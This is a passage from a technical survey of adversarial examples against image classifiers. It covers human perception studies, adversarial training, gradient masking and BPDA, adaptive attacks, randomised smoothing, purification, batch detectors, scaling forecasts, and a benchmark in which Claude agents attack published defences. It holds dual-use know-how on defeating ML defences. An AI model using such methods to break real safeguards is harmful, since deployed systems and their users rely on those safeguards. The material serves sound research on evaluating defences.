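People recognise the same objects without making the same mistakes, but perturbations do have some effect on them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once and added a layer that blurred the pictures as the eye does. The changes were visible, with a limit of 32 levels out of 255, which is 16 times the limit in the attack on the pig.

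Any visible noise might make people less accurate. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength and texture but broke its match with the object. The table shows how many people did worse on the adversarial pictures:

| Pair of classes | Worse than on unaltered pictures | Worse than with the perturbation upside down |
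|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spider and snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

In another test, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a person might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the class the attacker was targeting more than half the time in all three groups.

People given unlimited time generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback between areas of the brain may correct the first impression. Alternatively, people may have their own adversarial examples, which attacks on networks without such feedback don't find.

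Zhou and Firestone asked 200 people to guess how a classifier had misread 100 altered handwritten digits, and 89% of them did better than chance. The alterations were visible and affected up to 14% of the pixels, so people may simply have noticed strokes of the wrong digit.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes from people's guesses and the relabelling experiment that the features behind these mistakes are not just noise or overfitting. It suggests that people may miss these features because human vision is less acute or can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture. The relabelling experiment supports the conclusion well. The guessing experiments add less, because they don't show that people can read perturbations too small to notice.

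If ordinary networks differ from people because they use fragile features, we might expect robust networks to classify images more as people do. Some evidence supports this. In a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, people judged pictures designed so that a robust network and an ordinary one would classify them differently, and their judgments tended to match the robust network's. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported in 2023 that pictures designed to steer a robust network's output also influenced people.

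In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four robust ImageNet networks would classify it differently. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. The networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

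The figures near 50% had to average 50%, because each picture had only two possible answers and the two networks being compared gave different ones, so one always matched the person's choice. The individual figures could still have differed, but none of the four networks stood out. A network that classified as people do would have matched their choices about 86% of the time.

Seventeen other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust ones did not agree with people detectably more often. The experiment shows that networks can resist small changes and still judge images very differently from people. It doesn't explain why small changes fool a classifier, because the pictures were new images and not small alterations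 of photographs. Adversarial training had taught the four original networks to keep their answers steady within 4/255 of ordinary photographs, but gave them no direct guidance about pictures further away.

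## Defences and how well they hold

Most defences train the classifier on altered pictures, try to remove the perturbation before classifying, or try to detect altered pictures and reject them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that proved ineffective when researchers reanalysed them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows to every training picture:

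minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it with a short attack. For each batch of pictures, it goes through these steps:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
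2. Run a few steps of PGD against the current parameters.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and calculate how the loss on the altered pictures changes with each parameter.
4. Update the parameters and move on to the next batch.

Adversarial training has to repeat the attack for every batch because the network's parameters keep changing, and a perturbation that fooled the network earlier may no longer work. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the usual 10 attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

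A one-step attack takes much less computation, but training with it can suddenly collapse. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network resists the single step but longer attacks succeed almost every time. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 kept 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the same comparison, only a multi-step method did better, and it took several times as much computation.

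Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On the leaderboard RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 without adversarial training classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack. After adversarial training with 20 million extra synthetic pictures, the same design scores 92.44% on unaltered pictures and 67.31% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found that the robust ones were substantially less accurate on unaltered pictures.

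A common variant, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered pictures. The trainer sets the penalty's weight, β. A larger β can lower ordinary accuracy without improving robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tried several values on one network. Raising β from 2 to 6 cut ordinary accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 71%.

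### Gradient masking

A defence can also stop an attack by making the gradient useless, even though the classifier still misidentifies the same altered images. Suppose the six-pixel classifier from the worked example first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel no longer changes the margin, so every gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But rounding doesn't change the picture that fooled the classifier with a budget of 0.2, (0.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7), so the classifier still labels it "airliner".

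An attacker who knows about the rounding can recover the gradient using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the classifier with rounding but calculate the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. For the six-pixel classifier, this recovers the original weights exactly.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, and none came with a proof that it would. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the other one partly. The two that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training.

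| Why the gradient fails | Example | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step has no useful gradient | Converting pixel values to coarse levels | Use a smooth stand-in for that step in the backward pass |
| The classifier behaves randomly | Resizing and padding each picture at random | Average the gradient over many runs |
| A very long calculation makes the gradient vanish or explode | Repeatedly adjusting the picture to look more natural | Approximate the whole calculation or rewrite it |

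A reader should suspect gradient masking if a one-step attack beats an iterative one with the same budget, or if Square Attack beats a gradient attack. Another sign is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation, since it could replace the picture altogether. Any of these results means that the search has failed and the robust accuracy it produced is too high.

### Adaptive attacks

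An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the defence. Using BPDA against a rounding step is a simple example. The attacker might also change the loss, attack a single component, or generate the images using a similar network that has no defence.

RobustBench shows how much this can matter by listing both the AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. In April 2026, three of its CIFAR-10 entries were additions to adversarially trained networks. Two use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The third passes the features through a system of equations designed to settle back to a stable state after a disturbance.

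| Addition | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original network, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable equations on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

All three additions made the network more robust on the standard test but less robust against the best attack known for each. For MeanSparse, that attack was BPDA. For the stable equations, it used pictures made on the original network.

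The more recent *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* adds a new last stage to the same WideResNet-94-16. This stage compares a picture's internal features with typical features for each class, calculated partly from the other pictures in the batch. It raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The paper reports that the design masks gradients, so its tests include attacks on the original last stage and on a smooth version of the new one, as well as Square Attack. This is much better than running AutoAttack alone. But the gain is 2.3 points, and adaptive attacks took between 2.2 and 7.1 points off the three additions in the table, so the new stage needs independent testing.

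RobustBench describes adaptive tests as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, so it accepts only classifiers on which a standard attack should be fairly reliable. This rules out classifiers with mostly zero gradients, random answers or an internal optimisation loop. RobustBench still invites adaptive attacks on every entry.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no future attack can overturn. It turns any classifier f into a new one that adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

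If f gives the top class on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, the new classifier's answer can't change for any perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5, a share of 99% gives a radius of 1.16 and a share of 80% gives 0.42.

The formula follows from how far an attacker can move the cloud of noisy copies. Shifting the picture by a distance d shifts the cloud by d/σ standard deviations, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap if d is small. The defender's worst case is a flat boundary with all the wrong answers on the far side and a shift directly towards it. The top class's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals R. Any other arrangement of wrong answers leaves the share at least as high.

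Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that covers at least that radius.

| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
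| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify. The method is also slow, because nobody can calculate p exactly and the program has to estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. The program uses a cautious lower bound for p, which leaves a 0.1% chance that a guarantee is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

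These radii are small for L∞ attacks. Changing all 150,528 input values by the same amount gives a perturbation with an L2 norm 388 times that amount. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers an L∞ budget of 0.0013, which is a third of one 8-bit level. The usual ImageNet budget is four levels.

Other methods prove robustness under L∞ directly. A program called a verifier calculates limits on the logits over all permitted perturbations, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of pictures for which the verifier proves that the classification stays correct. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, because a proof rules out every permitted attack. The networks in these tests are small, and provable robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. RobustBench lists a five-layer network with 32.24%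 certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Better attacks could therefore lower the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.4 points, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

### Cleaning up and detecting altered pictures

Cleaning up the input is attractive because it doesn't require changing the classifier. Early versions compressed the image or rebuilt it from patches of other images, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke these defences completely. The best-known modern version, DiffPure, adds noise to mask the perturbation, then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images from random noise. Habibi and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, but that test can use an inaccurate gradient for the long clean-up process. In *Robust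 Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure using PGD with a more accurate gradient, and its robust accuracy fell to roughly 50%.

Detectors have a similar record. An attacker who knows about a detector can add its score to the loss and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

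*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that examines pictures in batches rather than one at a time. It compares the classifier's internal features for recent pictures with those for a reference set of clean ones, measuring how widely the features spread and how they respond when it adds a little random noise. To set the alarm threshold, the detector mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random many times and records how large a difference arises by chance. This fixes the rate of false alarms on clean batches in advance.

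An earlier detector of the same type caught 91% of altered batches of 100 pictures, but only 59% of altered batches of 20. USAD caught almost every altered batch of 10 at a budget of 4/255. Zhou and colleagues also report that it withstood an adaptive attack, which puts it ahead of many earlier detectors. However, ten other methods have been bypassed, which is a reason to wait for other teams to test USAD with their own attacks.

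Even a perfect test score would leave limitations. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so someone still has to find the altered pictures. The smallest share of altered pictures tested in a batch was 20%, but an attacker who needs only one success can hide a single altered picture among hundreds of ordinary ones. A harmless change, such as a new camera, may also set off the alarm.

### The best scores so far

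In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was still the WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. Wu and colleagues got a slightly better result, not listed on the leaderboard, with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates each patch to the others.

Reznik and colleagues checked the AutoAttack scores of four robust networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a sample size that leaves a margin of error of about 3 points. The best was a Swin-L transformer, which was among RobustBench's 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a much higher score for ViT-g/14, a transformer with a billion parameters, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

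| Pictures and L∞ budget | Network | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Even the best of these networks misclassifies at least a quarter of the pictures under attack. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is only half as large, so the ImageNet figures don't show that larger pictures are easier to defend.

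The CIFAR-10 record has nonetheless risen well above the 44.04% that RobustBench gives for the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues. Much of the improvement comes from synthetic training pictures. A smaller transformer that Wu and colleagues trained only on real CIFAR-10 pictures kept 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 73.8% when 90% of the training mixture was synthetic. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues trained on a collection of a billion pictures. To keep the computation manageable, they showed the network most of the pictures at a width of only 84 pixels and used attacks of two or three steps.

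### A forecast ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and computing could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. With perfectly realistic pictures and unlimited computing power, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 90%.

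Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their record network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

The researchers also showed people some of the pictures with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would label about 90% of the attacked test set correctly. In the other 10% or so, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A horse, for instance, might no longer look like one. This can happen because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and an attacker can fool a robust network only by changing features that people also use. If the estimate is right, a network could score well above 90% only by assigning labels that people would reject. The study of people was small, so the exact figure is uncertain.

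Progress since then has been slow, as the formula predicts for any practical amount of computing. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the 2024 record by 1.3 points, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reported 76.4%, which is 2.7 points above that record. Neither result tests the ceiling. The forecast extends a curve from a single family of networks over nine powers of ten, and a different design can shift the curve. After similar training, a transformer scored 71.31%, while a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many parameters scored 70.69%.

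Habibi and colleagues avoid adversarial training. Their network consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators, so each unit pulls its neighbours towards a consistent state. It first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, and then learns to classify. It reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, so it shouldn't be ranked with the other results. Robustness fell sharply when they raised the dimension of each oscillator from two to four, even though accuracy on unattacked images rose. They checked for gradient masking with transfer and black-box attacks, but given what happened to DiffPure under AutoAttack, an attack designed for this network would be more informative.

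### Robustness to one kind of change

In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, networks trained against L∞ attacks did badly under L1 and sparse attacks. Training with an L∞ budget of 8/255 includes no images in which an attack has changed a pixel from black to white.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their billion-parameter ImageNet model only against L∞ attacks, but it resists other attacks better than earlier models did. It scores 71.0% under L∞, 70.4% under L2 and 46.7% under L1. The L2 and L1 scores are about 14 and 13 points above the previous best for models with L∞ training. Scale therefore helps with unfamiliar attacks, but under L1 the model still loses almost half of its ordinary accuracy of 83.9%. The lowest of the three scores is the best guide for a defender who doesn't know which kind of change to expect, though it doesn't measure resistance to stickers or rotations.

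### AI agents that break defences

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, which is one reason weak defences survive. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can design these attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures within a fixed budget. The agent breaks the defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half the normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 that teachers rewrote as clear exercises for students.

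The first results came out in March 2025 and the latest published ones in July 2025:

| Agent | Exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 perform almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many published defences. Carlini and colleagues conclude that success on tidy exercises is a poor predictor of success on real code.

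The March tests also recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in a form it could attack, and obtained a gradient for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had tried any attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When the gradient existed but was no use for an attack, the agent never found the right fix.

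A defence that survived these agents has therefore not shown much strength. A successful attack is not conclusive either, since Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings. The tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so researchers can afford to run such an agent on their own defence before publishing it. The scores predate the AI models of 2026, so they are better read as a minimum than as the current level.
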